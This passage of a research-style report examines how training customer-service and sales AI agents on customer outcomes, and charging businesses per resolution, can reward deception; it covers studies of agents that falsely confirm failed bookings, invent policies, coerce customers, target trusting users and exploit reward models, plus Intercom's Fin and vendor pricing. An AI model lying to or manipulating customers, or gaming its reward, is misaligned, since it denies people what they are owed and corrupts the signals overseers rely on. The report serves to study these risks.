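With natural logarithms, a buyer who saves 30 percent in two rounds scores about 0.18, and one who saves the same in eight rounds scores about 0.10. The formula therefore rewards whatever makes the seller give in quickly, whether the buyer is angry about a real defect or feigns anger to get a discount. The evolved buyers closed more deals, saved more and took fewer rounds than buyers with no emotion or one fixed emotion. A vendor could run the same search on a sales agent's prompt, since nothing in the method is specific to buyers. But the sellers were language models, and Long and colleagues attribute the effect to how such models respond to emotional words, so it may not carry over to people.

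### Training on users' approval

Training on customers' approval can also teach deception, as Williams and colleagues found in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings in a chat window. They compared the result with the same model before training.

In one experiment, an agent helped users make bookings through a system that sometimes returned an error. Training taught the agent to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of wanting it. Users gave their feedback during the conversation, before they could discover that they had no booking. This is the same fault as a support agent announcing a refund that the payment system has refused, except that here the training produced it.

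When 2 percent of the simulated users were gullible, the trained models manipulated only those users, so the fault is hard to find by reading transcripts. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing no gullible user, and would otherwise probably find one to four odd conversations among more than 95 good ones.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed safety examples into the training, and they used a second language model to filter problematic replies out of the training data. Both remedies helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by leading to subtler manipulation. Filtering can make manipulation subtler because it removes the crude lies and leaves the ones the second model failed to recognise, which still earn approval.

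Llama-3-8B is far behind the models vendors use now, and the users were simulated, so the deception rates in these experiments are of little use as forecasts. The finding about remedies remains more useful because it depends on what the filter misses, and no vendor has a perfect filter.

### Support agents that know what the customer is owed

A false statement by a support agent may be a lie or a mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates the two by first testing what the agent knows. Its main experiment states an incentive in the prompt and involves no training.

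The model first reads the company's policy and a customer's record, then answers a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to their card. Only cases it answers correctly count. The same model then chats for up to ten turns with GPT-4o-mini, which plays the customer, and must end by taking either the action the customer is entitled to or the one the company prefers. GPT-5.1 then reads the conversation and may record a lie only if it can quote the false sentence.

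The test has 112 cases in eight areas, including shop refunds, subscription cancellations, health-insurance claims and debt collection. The customer is in the right in 64 of them. The other 48, in which the agent should refuse, were included to check that the judge doesn't treat every refusal as a lie. Each model played every case under three kinds of prompt. The first was an instruction to resolve the request accurately. The second added a private note that, for example, cash refunds count as losses on the agent's record and that the agent should avoid paying one "by any means available". The third was an explicit instruction to deny the customer's entitlement, with sample excuses.

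With the accurate-resolution prompt, none of the 16 models with published figures lied in more than 2.1 percent of conversations. With the incentive, the 18 models lied in about a quarter of conversations on average, but the rates varied widely between models. The table gives the lie rates for five models when the customer starts with medium trust in the agent.

| Model | Incentive only | Instructed to lie |
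|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.2% | 85.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lies readily when told to and seldom otherwise, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lies in half of the conversations where it has an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. A business choosing an agent would miss this difference if it tested only whether the agent refuses instructions to lie.

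The phrase "by any means available" is close to an instruction, so the incentive figures are probably higher than a milder note about costs would produce. The definition of a lie is also broad. In about a third of the conversations with a lie under the incentive, the agent also told the customer about the option they were entitled to, perhaps after inventing a fee or a deadline. For the 15 models whose transcripts the researchers kept, leaving out those conversations lowers the average lying rate from 21.9 to 14.7 percent.

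How the agents lied depended on the kind of request. Across the incentive and instructed conversations, at least 82 percent of lies involved an invented policy in every area except debt collection. In subscription cancellations, where the company wants to keep the customer, 95 percent of lies involved a false policy and 90 percent involved coercion. Human staff were accused of the same kinds of pressure in the AOL cases, though here the researchers had asked for some of it.

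The customers differed only in how much they trusted the agent. All of them could look up the policy, but those with high trust usually took the agent's word. The 11 models that lied most did so in about 38 percent of conversations whatever the customer's trust, so the incentive alone did not lead them to target trusting customers. But lies to trusting customers succeeded 58 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for sceptical customers. Trusting customers caught 32 percent of the lies they were told, while sceptical customers caught 72 percent.

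An agent that trained on these outcomes would therefore earn about three times as much from lying to trusting customers.

### A training run that did not increase lying

The same researchers then ran a training experiment whose results count against a simple version of the argument. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring about the action the company prefers, such as giving store credit when the customer is entitled to cash, and measured how often it lied under the incentive prompt in cases it hadn't trained on.

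Before training, the model lied in 51 percent of these conversations. After it was trained to imitate the most successful of several attempts, the rate was 52 percent. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse conversations, gave 50 percent, and reinforcement learning on whole conversations gave 53 percent. None of these rates differs reliably from the starting point. When training rewarded the opposite outcome, the one the customer is entitled to, imitating successful attempts reduced lying to 40 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that 11-point fall was 3 to 18 points.

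The null result has several possible explanations. One is that lies were seldom rewarded. The judge found a lie in about 30 percent of the training conversations, but only 10 percent of the conversations ended in the company's preferred outcome. At most a third of the conversations with a lie can have earned the reward, and possibly far fewer, so the training did little to encourage lying. That explanation would fit the argument, which requires that steering raise the count.

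The training was also light, with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning and small updates. The researchers ran each method with two random seeds and did not tune the settings. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used 1,024 attempted bargains in every step. The measurement was too coarse to detect an increase as small as El and Zou's, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches. For the imitation method, the uncertainty around the one-point rise ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 9.

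When the researchers rewarded conversations by whether the judge had found a lie, instead of by the final action, lying under the incentive still didn't clearly increase. When they rewarded lying, the best estimates were rises of 5 and 8 points, and both ranges included zero. The lies that the model told without an incentive succeeded more often, with the success rate rising from 41 to 77 percent. But it also rose to 76 percent when the researchers rewarded honesty, so the more likely cause is training on those conversations at all, rather than the reward for lying. These percentages probably rest on few cases, because models rarely lie without an incentive.

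A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, started at 21 percent. The figure rose to between 23 and 25 percent after training for the company's outcome and fell to 17 or 18 percent after training for the customer's. The directions match the argument, but the uncertainty ranges are wide enough to include large changes either way.

### What simulated customers can and cannot show

Language models played the customers in all the training above. With simulated customers, nobody loses money, and researchers can send the same customer to an agent before and after training, so any difference comes from the training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with identical goods, limits and random seeds. If an agent learns to overcharge in such a test, the reward and training method are enough to teach overcharging, at least with customers like those.

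These results depend heavily on the simulated customer, which the researchers choose. In the test of support agents, changing a few paragraphs in the customer's prompt, and the score used to select them, tripled the success rate of a lie. The same change could determine what an agent learns. Suppose an honest reply earned the reward in 40 percent of conversations. Training would make lies rarer if they succeeded 18 percent of the time, but if they succeeded 58 percent of the time, they would replace honest replies.

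Simulated customers can be easier or harder to fool than real ones. El and Zou point out that real shoppers can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which their simulated shoppers could not do. For example, a shopper who has owned watch cases may know that a case described as silicone is made of something else. The simulated customers in the test of support agents could look up the official policy mid-conversation, and often did. Real customers may not know where to find it or may be unable to check it during a call. The simulated customers in these experiments also never saw a later bank statement, which is where a real customer would discover many false answers.

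GPT-4o-mini played the customer, choosing between the pitches that El and Zou's models wrote. El and Zou also note that it may prefer writing that resembles its own. If so, an agent that learned to write more like GPT-4o-mini would win more simulated sales without becoming better at selling to people.

The gain in appeal among simulated customers carried over to people. Of 40 people recruited, 38 passed attention checks and had their answers counted. Each person saw about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent among simulated customers. The reported probability of getting this result by chance, less than one in 5,000, is somewhat too low because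 the calculation assumes that answers from the same person are independent.

The human test doesn't show that people were persuaded by false claims. It covered 49 products, and 2.6 percent of pitches contained misrepresentation, so only about one of the trained model's descriptions would have contained any. The participants also spent no money and never received the product, so they never found out whether a description was accurate.

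Other evidence from real people concerns different situations. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues don't reliably predict whether people change their minds, so in all the studies here that count lies or score honesty, a rise in measured dishonesty need not mean an equal rise in harm. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o reached real users, but training on their ratings was only one of its changes.

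A direct test would randomly assign real customers to agents trained on outcomes or agents trained on answers, and later check each customer's records and opinion. A vendor could run this test more easily than a university because it already has the conversations.

A simulated customer is close to a real one, though, when the buyer is an AI. El and Zou point out that shoppers may come to rely on AI assistants that read product descriptions and buy on their behalf. A sales agent trained against GPT-4o-mini would then have practised on something much like its actual customers, and could directly use whatever it learned about fooling them.

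## How companies use outcomes to train and select their agents

Customer-service vendors have millions of conversations with real people and a record of how each one ended, which the experiments with simulated customers lacked. Intercom says that for its agent, Fin, it uses customers' reactions directly to train the part that finds help articles, trains some of the language models on a prediction of those reactions, and runs live tests on customers to decide which version to release. In February 2026 it was not yet updating a language model directly from live conversations. This account comes from Intercom's statements and one press report that relies on the company. Published papers with fuller methods describe systems at other companies, and most of those systems learn from something other than the customer's reaction.

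### Fin Apex 1.0

Until March 2026, Fin used other companies' models to write its main answers, starting with versions of OpenAI's GPT and later switching to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, the company then moved nearly all of Fin's English-language chats and emails to Apex 1.0, a model it had trained itself. In a comparison that Intercom gave to the technology news site VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1 percent of issues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6 percent.

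In Intercom's own benchmarks, Apex resolved 20 more of every 1,000 conversations than GPT-5.4. VentureBeat does not report how many conversations the benchmarks cover, whether the customers were live, or how many resolutions were only assumed. Intercom also reports in its post that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68 to 75 percent. This before-and-after comparison covers a single business, and Intercom presumably chose it because the rise was large.

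Intercom built Apex by post-training a model whose weights are public. It won't name that model and says only that it has hundreds of billions of parameters. VentureBeat reports that the company used reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes", but the phrase is the reporter's, not a quotation from Intercom. Intercom's own post doesn't mention reinforcement learning. It credits tests built from billions of data points about customer-service conversations and calls the arrangement a flywheel. Intercom's research team, the Fin AI Group, lists among its research areas training with GRPO, one of the algorithms that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used on their bargaining agents. Intercom probably trained Apex on outcomes in some form, but these sources don't explain how it calculated the reward.

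### A model that predicts resolutions

Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, gave the most technical account of the company's rewards on the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026, a month before Apex launched. Intercom had built what Reid called a resolution model, which estimates whether an answer has resolved the customer's question and replaces the signal a real customer would give. The reward depends partly on this estimate and partly on the answer's length and use of bullet points, and other language models act as judges.

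Reid was describing models that Intercom used for parts of Fin while Claude Sonnet still wrote the main answers. Intercom may well have trained Apex with a similar reward, but it has not confirmed this.

Like an answer-based reward, this reward can be computed from the agent's text without a customer. But the resolution model's score estimates R(x, y), the average outcome reward that reply y earns from the customers who might read it, which depends on how they react. If past customers believed the story about the temporary hold and went quiet, an accurate resolution model gives the story a high score, and the agent can learn to tell it without talking to any customers.

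Replacing customers with a prediction makes some kinds of steering harder to learn, because the agent can't experiment on real people to discover tricks that never worked in the old conversations. But it can exploit errors in the prediction. Suppose Fin has almost never told a customer that a billing fault will correct itself in five days. The resolution model then has few examples of that reply, so it scores the reply by its similarity to others. A confident answer with a definite date resembles many answers that did solve a problem, so the model might predict a resolution rate of 0.8 when the real rate would be 0.6.

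The other parts of the reward could outweigh this if they count for enough. Suppose the reward is simply m + w · j, where m is the predicted chance of a resolution, j is a judge's score for the answer and w is the weight on that score. If the prediction is accurate, m is 0.6 for the false reply to the billing fault and 0 for handing the customer over. A judge with access to the accounts might score the false reply 0.1 and the handover 0.9, in which case training favours the handover when w is above 0.75. A judge with access only to the conversation might score the false reply 0.7 and the handover still 0.9, and w would then have to be above 3. Reid did not give the weights or say what information the judges have.

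Customers' reactions more directly affect Fin's retrieval model, which picks out help articles that might contain the answer before Fin responds to a question. Reid said that Intercom trains this model heavily on real feedback, so that when a customer confirms that an answer worked, the model learns which kind of article suits the question. Fin's notice to businesses describes the aim as learning "from every successful resolution" and lets them opt out of having their data used. The retrieval model has less scope to steer customers because it can only choose among existing articles. It could still learn that an article about temporary holds quiets more double-charged customers than one that tells them to contact the accounts team.

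### Turning a customer's reply into a label

Fin also needs a way to decide whether a customer's reply means that the answer helped. Ribeiro (2025), a scientist at Intercom, describes a small classifier that does this in *Was that helpful?* Its input is only Fin's last turn and the customer's last turn. It labels the customer's feedback as positive, negative or absent, and predicts whether the reply contains a follow-up question and whether the customer has ended the conversation. For example, "Yeah thx" after instructions for cancelling a subscription is positive feedback, while "No, thanks. That's all" after an offer of more help ends the conversation without giving feedback.

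Intercom trained the classifier on about 900,000 English interactions, labeled by the large language model that had been doing the job. The classifier and the original model agreed on the type of feedback 96.5 percent of the time. Ribeiro then used Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning enabled, as an independent judge on 5,000 examples. When the classifier reported positive feedback, the judge agreed 85 percent of the time. The classifier also caught 77 percent of the messages that the judge labeled negative. The original model did about equally well on both measures. Roughly one in seven of the classifier's positive labels is therefore doubtful, though the judge may sometimes be wrong.

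Some of these errors count a request for help as positive feedback. In one conversation, Fin told a customer that only a human could unlock their card, offered to connect them, and asked whether that was what they were looking for. The customer replied, "Yes please". The larger model labelled this as positive feedback, while the new classifier correctly recorded none. Positive feedback makes a resolution confirmed, so such an error could credit Fin with solving a problem that needed a human.

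The classifier agreed with the larger model 99.8 percent of the time on whether the customer had ended the conversation. Most of that agreement was on messages that don't end a conversation, since Ribeiro's other figures imply that only about 1.5 percent do. When the classifier predicted an ending, the larger model disagreed 8 percent of the time. Ribeiro points out that this kind of mistake can make Fin leave while the customer still needs help.

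Even a perfect classifier would label a customer's thanks for a false answer as positive feedback. Intercom seems likely to build its resolution model from these labels, though it has not described doing so. If it does, the model learns to predict whether customers will thank the agent or stop replying, regardless of whether their problems were solved.

### What Apex 2.0's figures measure

Intercom has since released Apex 2.0. On Fin's product page, Intercom claims that the model produces 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5 percent fewer hallucinations (made-up claims). These are probably relative changes, like Intercom's other percentages. For example, on Fin's page for software developers, Intercom gives Apex 1.0's lead over the other companies' models as 2.8 percent, which is the relative increase from 71.1 to 73.1.

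For the shop with 250 confirmed and 420 assumed resolutions, 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions would be about 272. The total might have risen from 670 to 692, or it might have stayed at 670 because 22 customers who would once have left silently now said thank you. The product page doesn't give the total or the number of assumed resolutions. The 8.6 percent also can't be compared with the figure in the Apex 1.0 announcement, which counted all resolutions together, so it doesn't mean that the second version improved three times as much as the first.

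Confirmed resolutions are still a better measure than assumed ones. An agent can raise the number of assumed resolutions by wearing customers out, but tired customers seldom say that the answer helped. The fall in hallucinations is also evidence against the simplest worry about outcome training, that agents will make more false claims as their results improve. In El and Zou's experiment, false claims became more common as the pitches won more customers, but Intercom reports fewer hallucinations and more confirmed resolutions.

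Neither figure covers customers who are satisfied because they believe something untrue. The product page doesn't define a hallucination. If it means a claim that the business's help articles don't support, then it excludes a reply that uses a real article's explanation of temporary holds to reassure a customer whom the shop has actually charged twice. That customer may well confirm that the issue is resolved. Leaving out information or pressuring the customer wouldn't count as a hallucination either. The improvement also can't be credited to training on outcomes alone, because Intercom changed the underlying model and the training data at the same time.

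The page also describes Apex for Procedures, a separate model that carries out multi-step requests. According to the page, the model produces 15 percent more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5 and 37 percent fewer hallucinations. Another passage calls these "major hallucinations", and a count of only major ones could differ a good deal from a count of all of them.

### Choosing the next version by live test

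Intercom was selecting models by outcome long before it trained Apex. *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025), a customer story by OpenAI, one of Intercom's suppliers, describes the procedure. Intercom first runs a new model on transcripts of past support conversations and checks whether it follows instructions and uses software tools correctly. It then tries the model with some live customers and compares resolution rates and customer satisfaction with those of the existing model. Intercom moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 this way within days.

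Reid said that Intercom tests every model on live customers before releasing it, and that it tested the switch from GPT to Claude Sonnet on several million interactions. Intercom needs tests that large because it cares about differences of a tenth of a percentage point. A vendor needs about 3.5 million conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 67.0 to 67.1 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. At two million conversations a week, collecting all seven million takes three and a half weeks.

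Choosing between versions of an agent in a live test optimises it as reinforcement learning does, but more slowly. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy slightly after every batch of conversations, while a live test changes it once per release, to whichever version produced more resolutions. Intercom used to test other companies' models, but now it tests models from its own training. Apex 2.0 has a different base model from Apex 1.0, but Intercom says it applied lessons from Apex 1.0's conversations with customers, so the version that wins one test can also influence the next version.

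Selection has little effect on rare problems, however. Suppose the billing fault accounts for one conversation in 100, and a new version gives the false reply in 15 percent of those conversations instead of 5 percent. If each false reply adds 0.6 resolutions on average, the overall resolution rate rises by 0.06 percentage points, too little for a live test to detect reliably. The test would therefore seldom pick a version because of the false reply, or catch the problem. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive because it rewards the reply in each conversation where it occurs, even if there are few of them.

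Intercom has a safeguard against the crudest steering, which Reid said is meant to avoid building "a deflection machine". He calls assumed resolutions soft and confirmed ones hard, and said hard resolutions run at about 30 to 40 percent of soft ones. A new version has to raise soft resolutions without lowering hard ones, and the ratio should stay roughly constant.

The following invented figures show what this check would catch among 1,000 conversations.

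| Version | Soft | Hard | Hard as a share of soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 500 | 175 | 35% |
| Asks for details until customers give up | 530 | 175 | 33% |
| Falsely reassures some customers | 520 | 182 | 35% |

The version that wears customers out passes if Intercom checks only that hard resolutions haven't fallen, but it looks suspicious if Intercom checks the ratio of hard to soft resolutions. The version that falsely reassures customers passes both checks, because some of the customers it misleads thank it, which counts as a hard resolution.

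Reid's example of a surprising test result shows how easily customers' impressions affect even the hard resolutions. Intercom assumed that faster answers were better for customers, and still believes it, but its tests showed that slower answers almost always lead to more resolutions, including hard ones. Reid suggested that a longer wait may make customers think the agent has done more work. If he is right, the delay is a mild form of steering. It changes what customers believe about an answer without improving it, and it raises the number he called Intercom's "ultimate ground truth".

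Intercom hasn't slowed its agent down to raise resolutions. It advertises Apex 1.0 as 0.6 seconds faster than the nearest competing model, so if anything the model leads in resolutions despite its speed. This reflects well on the company's judgement, but Intercom could override the metric only because it had noticed the effect of delay. An agent that learned to sound as though it had searched more thoroughly would raise hard resolutions for the same reason, and that would be more difficult to notice than a delay, which anyone can time.

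### What Intercom has not published

Intercom's accounts of Apex omit the reward formula and the weights of its parts. They give no figures for complaints, or for customers who return through another channel after a counted resolution, and they describe no test for deception. The closest measure is the hallucination rate, but Intercom reports only that it fell by 16.5 percent. That could be a fall from 2.0 to 1.67 percent of answers, or from 0.20 to 0.17 percent. At two million answers a week, the higher rate would still leave more than 33,000 answers each week with something made up.

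Less is known about Intercom's competitors. Intercom wrote in March that vendors such as Decagon and Sierra would need their own models and were only starting to hire people who could build them. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, told VentureBeat that nobody else would have one for a year or more. Both claims come from a rival announcing a product. Even if they are true, competitors may still optimise for outcomes, since any vendor with enough conversations can use live tests to choose between other companies' models, as Intercom did for years. VentureBeat reported at the launch that no one could license Apex separately, but Intercom now sells developers access to it, so agents without the Fin name may run on the same model.

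### Learning from support staff

Airbnb trains its customer-support models on the judgement of its support staff. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a model that drafts replies for human employees, who decide what to send. For each case, the employee saw two drafts and marked which was better and by how much. They also recorded whether they had used it and why, rated the help articles behind it, and added any that were missing. Forty employees did this for more than 5,000 cases, each handling about 11 a day alongside their normal work. Airbnb could then retrain its models in weeks instead of three months.

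After retraining on these records, the share of factually correct replies that also followed policy rose from 85.1 to 88.2 percent. The employees preferred the new model's drafts in 60 percent of comparisons and the old model's in 33 percent. Helpfulness, as scored by language models, rose from 0.658 to 0.713.

The reward here is answer-based, and the employee who supplies it can look up the booking. An employee who sees that Airbnb has charged a guest twice will not prefer a draft that calls the second charge a temporary hold, even if that explanation would satisfy many guests. But employees under pressure to close cases may come to prefer drafts that close them.

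Zhao and colleagues also found that asking people which draft they prefer is not enough. They compared training on drafts that staff had marked as clearly better with training only on drafts that staff had both preferred and adopted, measuring how closely the model's choice of sources matched the employees'.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Match with staff on sources |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
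| Drafts staff clearly preferred | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Drafts staff preferred and adopted | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone made the replies score higher on helpfulness but lower on sourcing. Adding the adoption filter removed about two thirds of the gain in helpfulness but made the sourcing better than it was before preference training. One likely reason is that employees are responsible for the drafts they send to guests, whereas choosing the nicer of two drafts has no consequences for the person choosing.

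### Simulated support desks

Another way to avoid rewarding a customer's mood is to train the agent in a copy of the business's systems and check what it did there. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026), from Uber AI Solutions, describes such an environment. The agent can look up accounts, orders, policies and earlier messages, and it can issue refunds, send replacements or lock an account after fraud. At the end of each attempt, a program compares the agent's actions with the correct ones and checks that it stayed within a set budget. The outcome reward is 1 or 0 and does not depend on what the agent wrote.

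That protects the reward from a customer who is easily pleased, but it doesn't penalize the agent for saying something false. According to Arora and colleagues, under outcome-only rewards, agents misrepresented a constraint in about 40 percent of the attempts that earned a positive reward, and fabricated something in about 3.8 percent of attempts. For example, an agent might issue the right refund but wrongly tell the customer that the shop never refunds a second purchase. The paper gives no sample size, model or method for these two figures, so they are best read as a company's report that the problem exists.

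The paper's remedy is to add more checks to the reward. One compares factual claims in the agent's reply with the data its tools returned, and another counts the records in the system before and after the attempt, in case the agent has created false ones. The paper doesn't report training any model with these checks, so it can't show whether they work.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), of the training-data company Surge AI, trained a model in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*. They built a simulated online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 customers, orders, policies and other entries, and wrote tasks such as finding out whether a customer qualifies for a refund. Experts broke each task into criteria, such as whether the reply points out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. A language model judged the agent's final reply, and the reward was the share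 of criteria met. The agent tried each of 1,000 training tasks 16 times.

The model met every criterion on 36.8 percent of 150 tasks it had not trained on, up from 25.4 percent. It also improved by 7.4 percent on the retail part of τ²-Bench, a separate test of customer service, so some of what it learned applied beyond the one invented shop.

Arora and colleagues' basic outcome reward counts a correct refund even if the agent's explanation was false. Mehta and colleagues' judge could accept a correct explanation even if the refund never went through, unless a criterion covers the refund itself. An agent gains nothing in either environment by persuading customers that their problem is solved, because neither reward depends on what customers believe. Neither paper claims that an agent now serving customers learned this way.

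### Predicting a sale and ending a call

In *SalesRLAgent*, Nandakishor M (2025) trained a program to estimate, after each turn of a sales conversation, the probability that the customer will buy. The estimates guide a human salesperson, and the program never writes to the customer. It was trained on 1.2 million conversations generated by GPT-4o and rewarded for accurate estimates, whether or not the customer bought.

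The paper reports a 90-day trial with 217 salespeople and 12,433 conversations. Salespeople who had the program's guidance converted 43.2 percent more customers than those without it. The author works for the company that makes the program. The paper gives neither group's conversion rate nor any measure of uncertainty. If the two groups were equal in size and the rate without guidance was 3 percent, the gain would be about 80 sales, which a few unusually good salespeople in one group could account for. If the rate was 30 percent, the gain would be about 800 sales.

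The predictor is not rewarded for steering conversations, but its users might benefit from doing so. A salesperson who sees the probability jump each time they mention that stock is running low has a reason to mention it again. Like Intercom's resolution model, the predictor estimates an outcome from the text of a conversation. If a company used its estimates as the reward for an agent that talks to customers, the agent would learn to say whatever raised them.

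Outcomes can also train an agent that cannot steer the customer. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) built an agent that follows the transcript of a human salesperson's call and can only wait or quit. Waiting costs money because the salesperson could be calling somebody else, and a completed sale earns its profit. The agent says nothing, so waiting doesn't change the conversation, and the customer's reaction in the formula for R(x, y) no longer depends on the agent's choice. The agent can earn more only by better predicting which calls will fail.

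Manzoor and colleagues used 11,627 recorded calls in which a European telecoms company tried to sell additional services to its customers. In hindsight, the best decision was to end the call at the first opportunity if it didn't lead to a sale, and to stay on the line if it did. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce these decisions from the transcript so far. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the outcome of each call determined which decisions the model was trained to imitate.

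On calls held back for testing, an agent that could quit after 60 or 90 seconds kept 130 of the 132 sales and cut total call time by 36 percent. A more aggressive version, which could also quit after 30 seconds, cut the time spent on failed calls by 54 percent. Manzoor and colleagues calculate that using the saved time for new calls would raise expected sales by up to 37 percent, but nobody has run the agent on live calls. The salespeople tended to wait until the customer said "no me interesa" (I'm not interested), which rarely happened early. The agent relied on subtler signs, such as whether the salesperson had reached the right person.

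The seller's and the customer's interests mostly align on these sales calls, because someone who doesn't want a new phone contract is probably glad of a shorter call. But if a support desk trained an agent the same way, with a penalty for every minute and a reward for every closed ticket, the agent would learn to hang up early on the customers whose problems are hardest to solve.

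## How charging by outcome encourages training on outcomes

Intercom charges businesses for resolutions, compares new versions of Fin by resolutions, and uses predicted resolutions in some of Fin's training. A company could do any of these without the others. Airbnb, for instance, trains models for its own support desk and doesn't charge anyone for the results. But charging per resolution gives a vendor a financial reason to raise the count, and more vendors have adopted this pricing since 2023.

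### From Fin's 99 cents to Zendesk's outcome budget

When Intercom released a test version of Fin in March 2023, it had to decide how to charge for it. Vendors usually charged for support software per seat, meaning per employee using it. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, explains in a case study that this didn't suit Fin because Intercom would earn less as Fin got better. If the agent worked well, a business with 1,000 support employees might eventually need only 200. Intercom also considered a fee per conversation. According to Chargebee, another billing company, businesses told Intercom they were uneasy about paying for every conversation with an unproven agent while still paying all their human staff. Intercom settled on 99 cents per resolution.

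Zendesk switched to charging for automated resolutions in August 2024 and claimed to be the first in its industry with outcome-based pricing (Zendesk, 2024), although Intercom had already been charging this way for more than a year. Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, later said the company hadn't known whether the change would help or hurt it in the short or medium term, according to *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026). Salesforce came next, and Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, says it phoned him first to ask how the pricing was working, according to *Eoghan McCabe on Intercom's AI agent Fin* (TBPN Digest, 2025), a summary of an interview. Besides charging $2 per resolution, Salesforce now negotiates some contracts with prices based on how much its agents cut costs by automating support conversations, PYMNTS reports.

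In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling support conversations. The report relies on one unnamed source. OpenAI had not announced the offer, and its rates and definition of success were unknown, as *OpenAI cambia las reglas* (Luis A., 2026) points out. If the report is right, it matters because OpenAI trains the underlying models itself, whereas many vendors of support agents rent theirs. The month before, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that corporate technology departments would turn to outcome-based pricing within 12 months, according to *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes* (Chang, 2026). Taylor also founded Sierra, so he had a commercial interest in the prediction coming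 true.

Zendesk went further in November 2026 with Unlimited, a plan with no charge per seat. The business sets an "outcome budget" and spends it at rates that start at $0.99 for a conversational outcome and $0.15 for an operational one, such as a back-office task that the AI completes. The plan is in early access. Zendesk still sells its seat-based plans, on which an automated resolution costs $1.50 if the business commits in advance and $2 if it doesn't. Díaz could not find the rate for automated resolutions in August.

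These announcements show what vendors offer but give little indication of how many businesses have accepted. Zendesk and Salesforce each sell several kinds of plan. Intercom, which renamed itself Fin in May 2026, provides the clearest indication of scale. It claims more than 12,000 customers for its agent, according to ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn*, and more than 30,000 for the whole company, according to Verdict's *Salesforce to acquire Fin for $3.6bn to expand AI agent services*.

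### What seats, tokens and outcomes reward

Suppose a vendor charges $0.99 per resolution and its agent handles a million conversations. Raising the agent's resolution rate by two percentage points produces 20,000 more resolutions and $19,800 more revenue. Under a fixed fee, the same improvement brings the vendor nothing directly, though a satisfied business may renew its contract or accept a higher fee.

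| Price | The vendor earns more when | Who bears the running cost of a failed conversation | Two more points on a million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | It signs or renews contracts | Vendor | Nothing directly |
| Per seat | The business employs more support staff | Vendor | Nothing directly, and perhaps fewer seats later |
| Per token | The agent reads and writes more text | Business | Nothing directly, and perhaps fewer follow-up messages to bill |
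| Per conversation | Customers write in more often | Business | Nothing directly, and perhaps fewer repeat conversations |
| Per outcome | More conversations meet the vendor's rule | Vendor | $19,800 |

Each of these prices rewards the vendor for something the business doesn't want. Sierra points out that a vendor charging by the seat has a reason to keep its AI from working too well. If seats cost $100 a month and a business cuts its support staff from 1,000 to 200, the vendor's monthly income from that business drops from $100,000 to $20,000. A vendor that charges by the token earns more when its agent asks five questions instead of looking up the answers, and it earns as much from a wrong answer as from a right one of the same length. According to Chargebee, businesses also told Intercom that token-based prices were hard to forecast.

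Of the prices in the table, only an outcome price earns the vendor more when a customer goes quiet, whether the agent helped that customer or the customer believed the story about the temporary hold. Vendors with other kinds of price also benefit from resolutions, since they need good figures to win business. But that benefit comes slowly, through renewals and new contracts, while a vendor that charges by outcome sees it on the next bill.

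Contract terms can delay that effect. Some businesses found it hard to predict what Fin would cost them, so Intercom began selling a year's resolutions in advance. If a business has bought 100,000 resolutions and Fin's resolution rate is two percentage points higher than expected, Intercom earns nothing extra until the business runs out, sooner than expected, and pays for more.

The definition of an outcome can reverse the incentive. On Zendesk's Unlimited plan, a conversational outcome is an eligible issue that the AI, a human or both resolve. For the billing fault that only the accounts team can fix, a vendor paid only for AI resolutions earns $0.59 on average from the false reply, because 60 percent of customers leave for good, and nothing from handing the customer over. If the Unlimited plan counts every case that an employee fixes, handing over earns $0.94, because employees correct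 the charge for 95 percent of these customers. The false reply earns $0.69, which includes the 10 percent of customers who persist until an employee helps them. The vendor therefore earns more by handing the customer over, even if Zendesk's check wrongly counts every silent customer as resolved.

But the business now pays the vendor 94 cents on top of the employee's wages. Unlimited may remove the vendor's reason to avoid escalations while giving the business a stronger reason to avoid them.

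### From the price to the reward

Charging by outcome changes an agent only through how the vendor responds. The vendor has to treat the billed outcome as its main measure, use that measure to choose which version to release, and then train the agent on it. The evidence is strong for the early steps and weaker for the later ones.

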